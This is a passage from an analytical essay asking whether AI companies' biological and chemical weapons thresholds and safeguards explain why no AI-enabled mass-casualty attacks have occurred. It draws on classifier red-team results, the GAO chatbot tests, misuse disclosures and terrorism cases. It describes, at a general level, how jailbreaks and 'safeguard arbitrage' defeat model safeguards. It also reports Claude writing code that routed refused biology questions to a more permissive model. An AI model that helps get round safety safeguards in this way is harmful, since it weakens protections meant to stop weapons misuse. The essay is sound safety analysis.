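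But to plan a margin, a company has to know roughly where the danger begins, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it doesn't. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it describes its understanding of potential attackers as limited, partly because of restrictions on access to information, and it is unsure how abilities translate into risk. Even the number of people who could already make a dangerous virus is in dispute. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates of about 30,000 people with the necessary skills and materials, while Righetti's central estimate a year later was about 89,000. Given this uncertainty, the distance between the first thresholds and real danger was probably due more to luck than to planning. Anthropic intended to leave a margin on test scores, but it could not say how many points separated a safe model from a dangerous one.

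The absence of attacks fits both explanations, since both imply that the early models could not have enabled many. To tell them apart, researchers could give similar groups of people progressively stronger models and measure both their written plans and their laboratory work. If the companies set a real safety margin, laboratory success should start to climb as planning scores approach the upper line. If they misunderstood the threat, laboratory success might stay flat far above that line, or rise early among people the tests never focused on, such as chemists or trained biologists. The Cambridge trial provides roughly one data point, for models that were still near the lower line, where both explanations predict little effect.

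The companies' own records would also help show whether the margin was planned. If it was, the records should include calculations, dated before the results came in, that link each score to an expected amount of harm. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, but Anthropic already shares its complete assessment with outside testers, who could confirm whether such calculations exist without revealing them.

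### The next threshold

Even if the first threshold was set below the point of real danger, the next one may not have been. CBRN-4, the higher level in Anthropic's policy until early 2026, concerned a model that could raise a second-rank state weapons programme to the standard of a first-rank one. Such a programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff. If the early models weren't dangerous in the hands of beginners because the laboratory work is hard, that difficulty would be much less of a barrier to people who do such work for a living.

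Anthropic also wrote in the card for Opus 4.5 that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods. Experts in its trial had produced substantially better protocols with that model than with earlier ones, but the protocols were still unworkable. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the next system card, thezvi thought it was correct to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

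Anthropic also treated uncertainty more leniently at the higher threshold than at the lower one. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, so it applied the protections. It reported "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6, but judged that the model had not crossed it. It had some grounds for the difference, since no expert had produced a workable protocol with the model's help. But every participant in the Opus 4 trial had also hit critical failures, and in May 2025 Anthropic had not considered that enough to rule out CBRN-3. It followed the same pattern with Mythos 5, which it later placed below CB-2 while admitting that this was much less clear than before.

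## Did the safeguards prevent attacks?

Safeguards can explain the absence of attacks only if somebody capable of an attack tried to use a model for it, the safeguards stopped him, and he had no other route that was nearly as good. Tests give fairly good evidence that Anthropic's classifiers stop most people who try to get past them. There is much less evidence that a capable attacker ever encountered them, or that he couldn't have switched to another model.

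Each of these requirements reduces the number of attacks that safeguards could have prevented. Suppose that models without safeguards would lead to one attack a year, that safeguards block 90% of the attackers, and that half of those blocked succeed some other way. The rate then falls to 0.55 attacks a year. Even safeguards this good would only about double the chance of the present record of eighteen months without an attack, from 22% to 44%.

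If attacks are as rare as Righetti estimated, safeguards had even fewer to prevent. In his model of lone attackers, a capable AI assistant adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic over eighteen months. Perfect safeguards would then have prevented an epidemic in roughly one of every 80 eighteen-month periods.

### What each safeguard can stop

Companies use several safeguards together because each one misses something. The simplest, training the model to refuse, stops people who ask plainly but does little against anyone who knows a good jailbreak. When Anthropic first committed to the ASL-3 standard, jailbreaks that worked on nearly any question were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

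Classifiers check the conversation separately from the model, so they can block an answer the model would have given. To train them, Anthropic described which uses are forbidden, which relate to weapons but may be legitimate, and which are clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each.

Monitoring is slower than live classifiers. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, which can catch jailbreaks that the live ones missed, but by then the user already has the answer. The company also pays $1,500 to $26,000 to people who report a serious jailbreak, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it can generate many similar examples and retrain the classifier on them. It says this often takes one to ten days.

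Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic exempts certain organisations after checking who they are and how they protect their systems. These exemptions are a risk if a trusted person turns out to be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that safeguards on models work less well against insiders, who already have authorisation.

In a later account of its policy, Anthropic described these ASL-3 measures as primarily aimed at people "with relatively modest resources and expertise". It expects an inexperienced attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the classifiers and monitors many chances to catch him. It says its protection is weaker where a little help would be enough, and it accepts that someone might get a good plan quickly and then carry it out without AI.

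A trained chemist who is stuck on one step may need only a few answers, so the safeguards are weaker against trained people, who are more likely to succeed, than against beginners. Most beginners would fail at the laboratory work anyway. It is therefore hard to give safeguards much credit for the absence of attacks, at least for the models of 2025.

The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, so Anthropic relied on the model's own refusals and its older protections to guard against chemical ones. The classifiers therefore cannot explain why there were no chemical attacks in the early part of the observation window. Chemical attacks have historically been more common than biological ones.

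### How hard are the classifiers to beat?

Anthropic judges its classifiers mainly by how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a subject. In a public challenge, it invited people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After the first seven answers, getting the last one took at least three more hours.

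The participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of it. Someone making a real weapon would have to judge the answers without a grader, and could waste weeks on a wrong one. However, the classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and the company warned that they might be easier to beat.

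The best published results are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, had people attack a series of increasingly refined systems, again with eight questions about weapons. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

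| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The improvement is probably real, though the numbers are small. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, so finding only two could easily have been luck. In 569,000 attempts they would have found about eleven, but they found five, which is less likely to be luck.

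The most recent system also checks signals inside the model as it writes, and it performed best. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to bypass it, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

That is a demanding definition of failure. A method that fully answered six of the eight questions would not have met it, nor would one that gave vaguer answers to all eight, though either might be useful to someone. Most of the paid testers could not beat the preceding system, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

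Getting past the classifiers often makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions while using two methods that got past them. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other, while guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who used the second method would get advice not much better than chance. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less. A stronger model could also lose some of its ability and still give better advice than Opus 4 did at its best.

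False alarms have become much rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations taken from ordinary traffic. The newest system flagged 0.05% when Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because a company is more likely to keep a filter on if customers rarely notice it. False alarms still affect some users more than others, though, and a virologist might trigger the filter every week while a novelist probably never will.

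If attackers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real catches. Suppose one conversation in a million came from a person planning a biological attack. The newest system would flag about 500 of the million, and at most one of those would be the attacker's. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had blocked thousands of dangerous-looking conversations even if it had stopped no attackers.

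Fifty hours of work would put off someone who was just curious, but perhaps not someone ready to spend a year on an attack. Aum Shinrikyo's members kept going for five years. The best hope of stopping someone that determined is that monitors would notice his 50 hours of failed attempts. The published tests measure how long it takes to beat the classifiers, but not how often monitors would notice in time.

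### Cases where safeguards failed

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and inquiries for Congress, secretly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning conventional attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, all four provided usable information, each in less than twelve hours. Two of the chatbots helped with a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two with damaging the electricity grid.

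GAO's requests triggered the companies' safeguards, leading to refusals, deleted text and a suspended account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. One company examined more than 300 of the prompts and said that about a third had produced refusals and another third had produced something less harmful than the investigators wanted, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO still got its plan, so a refusal rate is a poor measure of protection against somebody who keeps asking.

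Monitoring doesn't seem to have made much difference either. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, but GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

The test is weaker evidence about how much the chatbots helped. GAO wrote that the information "wasn't new", and that the chatbots compiled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. But nobody tried the same task with only a search engine, so GAO did not measure uplift, as Anthropic pointed out in its reply. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Some of the chatbots' answers were wrong, including inaccurate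 maps and a proposed date when the expected event was not taking place.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots. All four companies said they had improved their products since the trials. OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and said the model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify OpenAI's findings.

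The GAO result is less damning for safeguards against biological weapons than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's classifiers block only a narrow class of information and would not cover a request about a car bomb or a substation, so GAO was mostly testing the ordinary refusals that protect against everything else. But the result is a concrete example of the case Anthropic had set aside as less likely, in which someone gets a plan within a day and needs no further conversation.

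Another test of ordinary refusals, also involving conventional attacks, gave a similar result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN had researchers pose as people interested in shootings, bombings and other violence. Eight of ten popular chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The best-known figure about biology comes from the Scale AI and SecureBio study of beginners working on computers. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim. Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyse what participants had written, mostly in free text, and found that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". That figure would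 include participants who never mentioned the safeguards, whether they had bypassed them easily or never triggered them.

He may well not have triggered the safeguards. The participants answered test questions about biology, many of which a student could reasonably ask. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, because it came out halfway through the study. The 89.6% figure is therefore mainly evidence that the safeguards on earlier models did not hinder sensitive biological work, and very weak evidence about the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.

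A person refused by one model can also try another. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 biology questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they should answer. It reports that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science questions. Someone could collect a full set of answers by taking each one from whichever model was willing to give it, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage". The questions are direct and involve no jailbreaks, so even a user with no technical skill would encounter these differences between models.

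Whether attackers could turn to less protected models matters more for explaining what prevented attacks than any single jailbreak does. Anthropic's classifiers could work perfectly and still prevent no attacks if a would-be attacker could get an equally good answer from a less careful company's model. The classifiers would matter most when the models they protected were much better than all the others.

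### What happens without safeguards?

Open-weight models offer a rough comparison group, because their developers can't monitor people who run them on their own machines, and users can remove the refusals with some further training. These models usually trail the best closed ones by months. If safeguards alone were preventing attacks, attacks should begin some time after open models reach the capability level at which companies decided closed models needed safeguards.

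OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, including by letting it search the web, as a well-resourced malicious user might. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models.

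In August 2025, open models were probably still below the capability level that had led OpenAI to add safeguards to ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier. They may not have been far below it, since o3 was already better than most virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The company that ran the study had an interest in releasing the model, but it at least tested what a user could do after removing the safeguards, which a test of the original model would have missed.

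It is harder to say when open models caught up with Opus 4 in biology. General test scores cannot show this, because a model may have caught up in programming while still lagging in virology. A good test would repeat OpenAI's work on gpt-oss with each strong open model and compare the results with Opus 4's on the same biological tasks. If open models took between six months and a year to catch up, they did so between November 2025 and May 2026.

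The table shows how little time this leaves for attacks to appear if an attacker needs three months to prepare. The last column gives the highest attack rate that is still consistent with seeing no attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Time for open models to match Opus 4 | Time left for attacks by late November 2026 | Chance of no attack, if the rate is one a year | Highest rate not excluded |
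|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 37% | 3 a year |
| 6 months | 9 months | 47% | 4 a year |
| 12 months | 3 months | 78% | 12 a year |

The comparison is therefore evidence against only the extreme claim that safeguards on the leading models have been preventing frequent attacks. It can't show whether safeguards prevent one attack every five years or none. If nobody had any safeguards and attacks happened at that rate, there would still be about a three in four chance of no attack in the full eighteen months.

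Attackers may also not use the best model available to them. Most people know a few famous chatbots and may never have heard of open-weight models. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, although companies rent out access to them. If would-be attackers mostly use the chatbot already on their phones, its safeguards could be preventing attacks even though a less protected model can be downloaded. The absence of attacks with open models would then partly reflect who uses them.

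This objection applies more to impulsive people than to serious plotters. Someone prepared to spend months learning to grow a virus can presumably also learn to run a different model. But impulsive people are less likely to complete the laboratory work, so the attackers whom famous chatbots can most easily stop are again those least likely to have succeeded.

The Cambridge trial is better evidence of what safety classifiers prevented than the record of attacks, because its beginners used models without classifiers and still gained no clear advantage. Classifiers therefore can't have stopped beginners from doing much with the models of mid-2025. There is no basis for the same conclusion about trained people or the models released in 2026.

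Open models will be a more useful comparison once they match a model that its developer has judged to be dangerous, as Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be in September 2026. If the delay is the same six months to a year, open models would reach that level between March and September 2027. The safeguards on Mythos 5.1 would then no longer prevent people from getting the same abilities.

Specialised biological tools, which are programs trained on genes or proteins to help scientists design new ones, are already widely available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The more dangerous tools were no less accessible than the others. Some developers try to make their tools safer by leaving hazardous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, left out viruses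 that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

These tools mostly help people who already know a lot of biology. Their availability weakens the case that restrictions on chatbots explain why no experts have attacked, but we can infer little from it about beginners.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders is a safeguard that applies whichever AI model an attacker uses. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "critical control point" because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. The median expert surveyed in 2025 thought that legally required screening and better protection against jailbreaks would together hold the yearly risk of an epidemic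 to 0.4%, even with capable AI.

Chan and colleagues describe two developments that weaken the screening of DNA orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA are spreading, and their owners don't have to order it from anyone. AI tools can also design sequences that work like a dangerous one but look quite different, and traditional screening relies largely on resemblance. Every AI agent tested on the ABC-Bench benchmark did better than the median human expert at tasks that included getting past screening. Marshall and colleagues list detailed guidance on evading screening among the few topics that they say every model should refuse, which makes screening and model refusals partly dependent on each other.

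Screening also does nothing to stop attacks with chemical weapons, or with pathogens taken from nature or from a laboratory where the attacker works. The attackers in Oregon, Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters all carried out their attacks without synthetic DNA.

Screening by sellers may still have helped to keep attacks rare, but many were screening orders long before Opus 4, so AI companies can't credit the effects to their own safeguards. If AI is enabling more people to design something dangerous, screening will become more important, because it can stop them from buying the materials to make it.

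The sellers' records might then be more informative than the AI companies' logs. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a virus may be a student, a worried parent or a novelist, but somebody who tries to buy part of its genome under a false name is more than curious. If such orders had risen sharply since May 2025, this would suggest that more people were trying and that screening was stopping some of them. If they had stayed flat, there would be less reason to think that any safeguard had been stopping many people.

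### Deterrence

Safeguards may have deterred some would-be attackers from ever asking a chatbot for help. A person who expects a chatbot to refuse him, keep a record and perhaps alert the police might drop his plan before he starts. That would prevent an attack but leave no blocked prompt, banned account or arrest, so outside observers could not distinguish it from a lack of interest.

The best argument for giving safeguards more credit than the visible evidence supports is that they may deter attackers from trying. The tests count only people who attack the classifiers, and those people are volunteers who have permission, a reward and no fear of prison. Even a filter that a skilled person could beat in 50 hours might deter a real attacker, because somebody might notice any of his failed attempts.

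But deterrence depends on what people believe about the safeguards, and the public evidence has given them reason for doubt. Anyone who followed the news in November 2026 could learn that four well-known chatbots had helped government investigators plan attacks, and that one company had suspended an account only after the work was done. People who know about open-weight models can also avoid company logs altogether by running one at home. Fear of monitoring would then mainly deter people who didn't know about that option.

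Refusals may be a poor deterrent. Zhang and colleagues observe that a refusal is easy to recognise, so it may prompt a determined user to look elsewhere. They suggest that plausible but wrong answers could work better, since the user would gain confidence while wasting effort. That might be true of an attacker, but as long as attackers are rare, safeguards will flag far more harmless users than attackers. A company that adopted this policy would mostly be lying to students and scientists, some of whom might then make dangerous mistakes in a laboratory.

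Ordinary policing also deters people, and did so long before chatbots existed. To credit AI safeguards with deterrence, we would need to know how many people would risk being caught buying chemicals or equipment but wouldn't risk being caught asking a chatbot for advice. There are probably some, because asking for advice comes first and is the easiest point to give up.

The firms that watch black markets for Anthropic might find indirect signs of deterrence. If people were paying high prices for jailbreaks that worked on biological questions, that would suggest they wanted help and found the safeguards a real obstacle. Police could also ask arrested plotters why they had avoided chatbots or stopped using them. A few honest answers would show that deterrence happens, but they would leave out the people it worked on best, who would never have been arrested.

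## What have people tried to do with the models?

Hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and some terrorist groups now use chatbots routinely. But the attacks publicly linked to chatbots have mostly involved guns and explosives. In the best-documented toxin plot involving a chatbot, in India in 2025, police arrested the suspects, who are not known to have made a usable weapon. Anthropic has found state-backed scientists using Claude for research that could help a weapons programme, though it cannot show that any of them meant harm.

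Failed plots and small crimes could be more informative than the absence of mass-casualty attacks, because there are more of them. Binder's database contains about nine events a year that stopped short of an attack. At that rate, there would have been thirteen or fourteen in the eighteen months since the release of Opus 4. If the true number were 27, twice as many, the increase would be hard to explain by chance, because at the earlier rate a total that high would occur less than one time in a thousand. But Binder's data end before that release, and there seems to be no comparable count for the period since. The available evidence comes from company disclosures, police cases and journalism, which give a fair idea of what people try but a poor idea of how often they try it.

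### Scientists using Claude from blocked countries

The most detailed disclosure is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in biology. The users were working scientists, several in state-backed programmes, who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some went through resellers, and others disguised their locations.

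| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the biological classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | A grant application, and later editing | Blocked the application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and editing, over several weeks | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models |
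| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A complete grant application, which Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | Let the work through |
| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A catalogue of toxins and a program to design variants | Let most of the work through |
| Redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

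Anthropic discovered the chikungunya case by investigating an account after a classifier blocked one of its requests. The proposal looked like civilian work, but the scientists planned to do it at a military research institute. The orthopoxvirus account shared internet connections with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they were in unsupported countries. A scientist who did the same research openly from a permitted country might never have attracted attention.

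Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz of the New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Experiments that could make a virus more dangerous can also help people design a vaccine against it. Even a candid interview with the scientists might not settle the question, because they may not know how their work will be used. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

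The users' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks, because anyone using Claude from a blocked country has to hide where they are, whether they work on weapons or on malaria. One scientist told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious, but researchers also hide details to protect unpublished results. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the cases before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right, but his claim goes further than the evidence Anthropic has published, which leaves out the countries, the institutions and most of the agents.

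These cases are reason to worry about state weapons programmes, but they do little to explain why no mass-casualty attack has happened. A government that develops a biological weapon usually keeps it in reserve. If Claude had helped such a programme succeed, there might be no casualties for decades, and the public record would look just as it does now.

The cases add some evidence on safeguards. In the bird flu case, the classifiers on the stronger models seem to have pushed the researcher towards weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards worked less well in the chikungunya case, where the scientists used a platform that sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for steering biology questions away from itself,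 because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. This is the "safeguard arbitrage" that Marshall and colleagues warned about, carried out by a business for its customers.

The orthopoxvirus application is the only one of the five for which Anthropic names a model that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities. The classifiers didn't block the application because it was about weakening the virus. As Anthropic notes, knowing which genes protect a virus from the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve that protection.

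### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The newspaper found "hundreds" of such users around the world from the summer of 2025 onwards. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, a summary for the technology site Gizmodo, Pearl (2026) writes that these appear to have been real users and not testers.

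ChatGPT answered some of them in detail. According to the newspaper's sources, specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed some of the instructions. The employees were judging how clear the instructions were. Most of the beginners in the Cambridge trial failed in the laboratory even though they also had clear explanations available.

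OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. The company banned the users but did not tell the authorities about them. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI's rule is to report a conversation when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. American law does not generally require companies to report even such conversations. Users also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions.

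A question is weak evidence of a plot, since novelists and students ask about poisons too, and some users enjoy trying to make a chatbot break its rules. A few hundred people is around one in a million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. If most of those few hundred people had been serious, police should have been finding far more plots than the nine or so a year in Binder's database, unless they were missing nearly all the plots.

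The large share of questions about poisons also suggests that the typical dangerous user has one victim in mind. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) recounts the newspaper's example of someone who got instructions for ricin, a toxin from castor beans, and then spoke of wanting to kill their parents. North Carolina police charged a woman in 2025 with trying to murder her husband. The Independent cites an officer's affidavit that she had used ChatGPT to research ricin and other poisons. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and the husband is now suing OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Even if the unproven allegation is true, the case is closer to a domestic poisoning than to bioterrorism.

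However, a small serious minority could still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people asked and ten of them meant it. If each had the same chance of finishing as the beginners with AI in the Cambridge trial, about 5%, there would be a roughly 40% chance that at least one of them finished. The chance of a completed attack would be much lower, since the trial covered only part of one.

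Nobody knows what proportion of these users were serious, partly because OpenAI banned them. A ban stops the conversation, but it also ends the company's chance to find out what the user does next. Police could have checked whether any of these people had bought materials or threatened someone, and even fifty such checks would have given a rough idea of how many were serious. But police would also have investigated dozens of students and novelists, which is a good reason not to report every question. A bill that the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in May would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats, according to Digi.no.

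### What terrorists have used chatbots for

ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, or about one every two months. These cases show that people who plan violence use these tools. They are not evidence that AI is causing more plots, because plotters are likely to pick up a popular technology just as everyone else does.

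The best-known American and Canadian cases are shootings. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given "significant advice" to the suspect in the mass shooting at Florida State University (Levenson, 2026, *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*). Families of the victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Canada have sued the company. Neither the investigation nor the lawsuit establishes that the attacker would have failed, or killed fewer people, without a chatbot.

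*ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a case linked to the car bombing at the Red Fort in Delhi, which killed 11 people. Investigators allege that one of the accused had asked ChatGPT about building rockets. They describe him as the group's engineer and say he tested rockets in a forest. His alleged research was therefore serious, but it concerned a different weapon from the one used in the bombing.

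The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from northern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. Her study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews in all, according to Ingram's *The handler was the app*. ADF Magazine reports that the groups had specialised AI units, trained members to use AI, and used chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and fix problems with weapons.

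In one case, fighters used a chatbot to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram says the group went on to capture its target base. Pearl objects that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much. That may well be true, and the evidence is former members' recollections, with no comparison group. But the fighters chose the chatbot, and a source that keeps answering questions in conversation and is already on someone's phone might change what people attempt even if it contains nothing new.

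Juelich wrote that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. This fits Broekaret and Clarke's observation, in an article on innovation by the Islamic State, that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. Chatbots meet that description, unlike biological weapons, so a group could adopt AI enthusiastically and still have no interest in pathogens.

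### A ricin plot in India

In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. Federal investigators charged all three in May 2026 with planning mass poisonings in public places on behalf of the Islamic State, according to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026). The investigators allege that the doctor had turned his home into a secret ricin laboratory. No court has yet convicted the men.

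Of the known cases in the observation window, this one most closely matches the attack that the companies' thresholds describe. The alleged plotters wanted many deaths, and one of them, a doctor with scientific training, used a chatbot. But the chatbot seems to have made little difference. The private firm Indago Technologies concluded that the doctor got his detailed instructions from a handler abroad, in an assessment circulated by WaterISAC, a security network for American water utilities (*Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India*, 2025). He used ChatGPT alongside ordinary search engines to look into materials and where to get them. If the attack had succeeded, it would have been hard to call AI-enabled.

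It is also unclear how close he came. Soon after the arrests, police were still testing the substance's purity and did not know the plan or the target, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports that investigators concluded he had not yet isolated the toxin.

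That would be a typical outcome. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mostly because the preparations were crude and impure. The count averages a little under one a year, so one ricin plot in eighteen months roughly matches the past rate.

The long record of failure is evidence of how often ricin attempts succeed, but it shows little about attempts made with AI. If 40 independent attempts all fail, a success rate above about 7% can be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level, whereas a single failure rules out only rates above 95%. Even if the doctor had relied on ChatGPT for everything, his failure would be compatible with almost any view of how much a chatbot helps.

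### Why has serious cyber misuse appeared sooner?

People began using AI for serious cyberattacks soon after the models became good enough to help. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of its hacking autonomously. By September 2026 the company had found every class of attacker it investigated working this way, from state services to lone individuals. Some attacked many victims at once, in campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. So many people are willing to misuse these models, and some of them get past the safeguards.

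But this does not mean that biological attacks should have appeared as quickly. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself. When an attempt fails, the attacker loses little, finds out within seconds and tries again. A person growing a virus may wait a week to learn that a step failed, and the model cannot do the lab work for them. The motives also differ. Stolen data brings in ransom money and useful intelligence, so hacking attracted large numbers of criminals and spies long before AI existed. Someone who makes a plague has no obvious buyer for it and may die from it.

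Anthropic's cases involving conventional weapons fall in between. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small software team to write guidance code for rockets. The members already had the hardware and some expertise, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. AI saved them a good deal of programming, but they still had to build and test the rocket. Biology is probably more like this case than like hacking, though a failed experiment is often harder to diagnose than a failed rocket.

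Hackers and weapons engineers show that many people are willing to misuse a model for money, intelligence or military advantage. But their behavior is weak evidence of how many people would use one to kill strangers with a disease.

### What the companies cannot see

Anthropic writes that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. If so, the lack of similar disclosures from other developers shows very little about what happens on their services. The chikungunya researchers put their difficult questions to another company's model, and that company would hold any record of the answers.

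Even a developer that looks hard for misuse will miss some of it. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will not keep their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one to hide its traffic. Nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and found that open ones stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. Careful plotters are also more likely than careless ones to choose these routes, so the people a company catches are probably less skilled on average than those it misses.

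Companies also don't publish a random sample of what they find. Anthropic chose its cases as the most notable and novel. It also reports searching 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and finding about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is more useful than five striking examples because it starts to show how often such work occurs, though Anthropic does not say how many of the efforts worried it. Because the search looked at activity linked to state institutions, it was bound to find state scientists and unlikely to find someone planning an attack alone.

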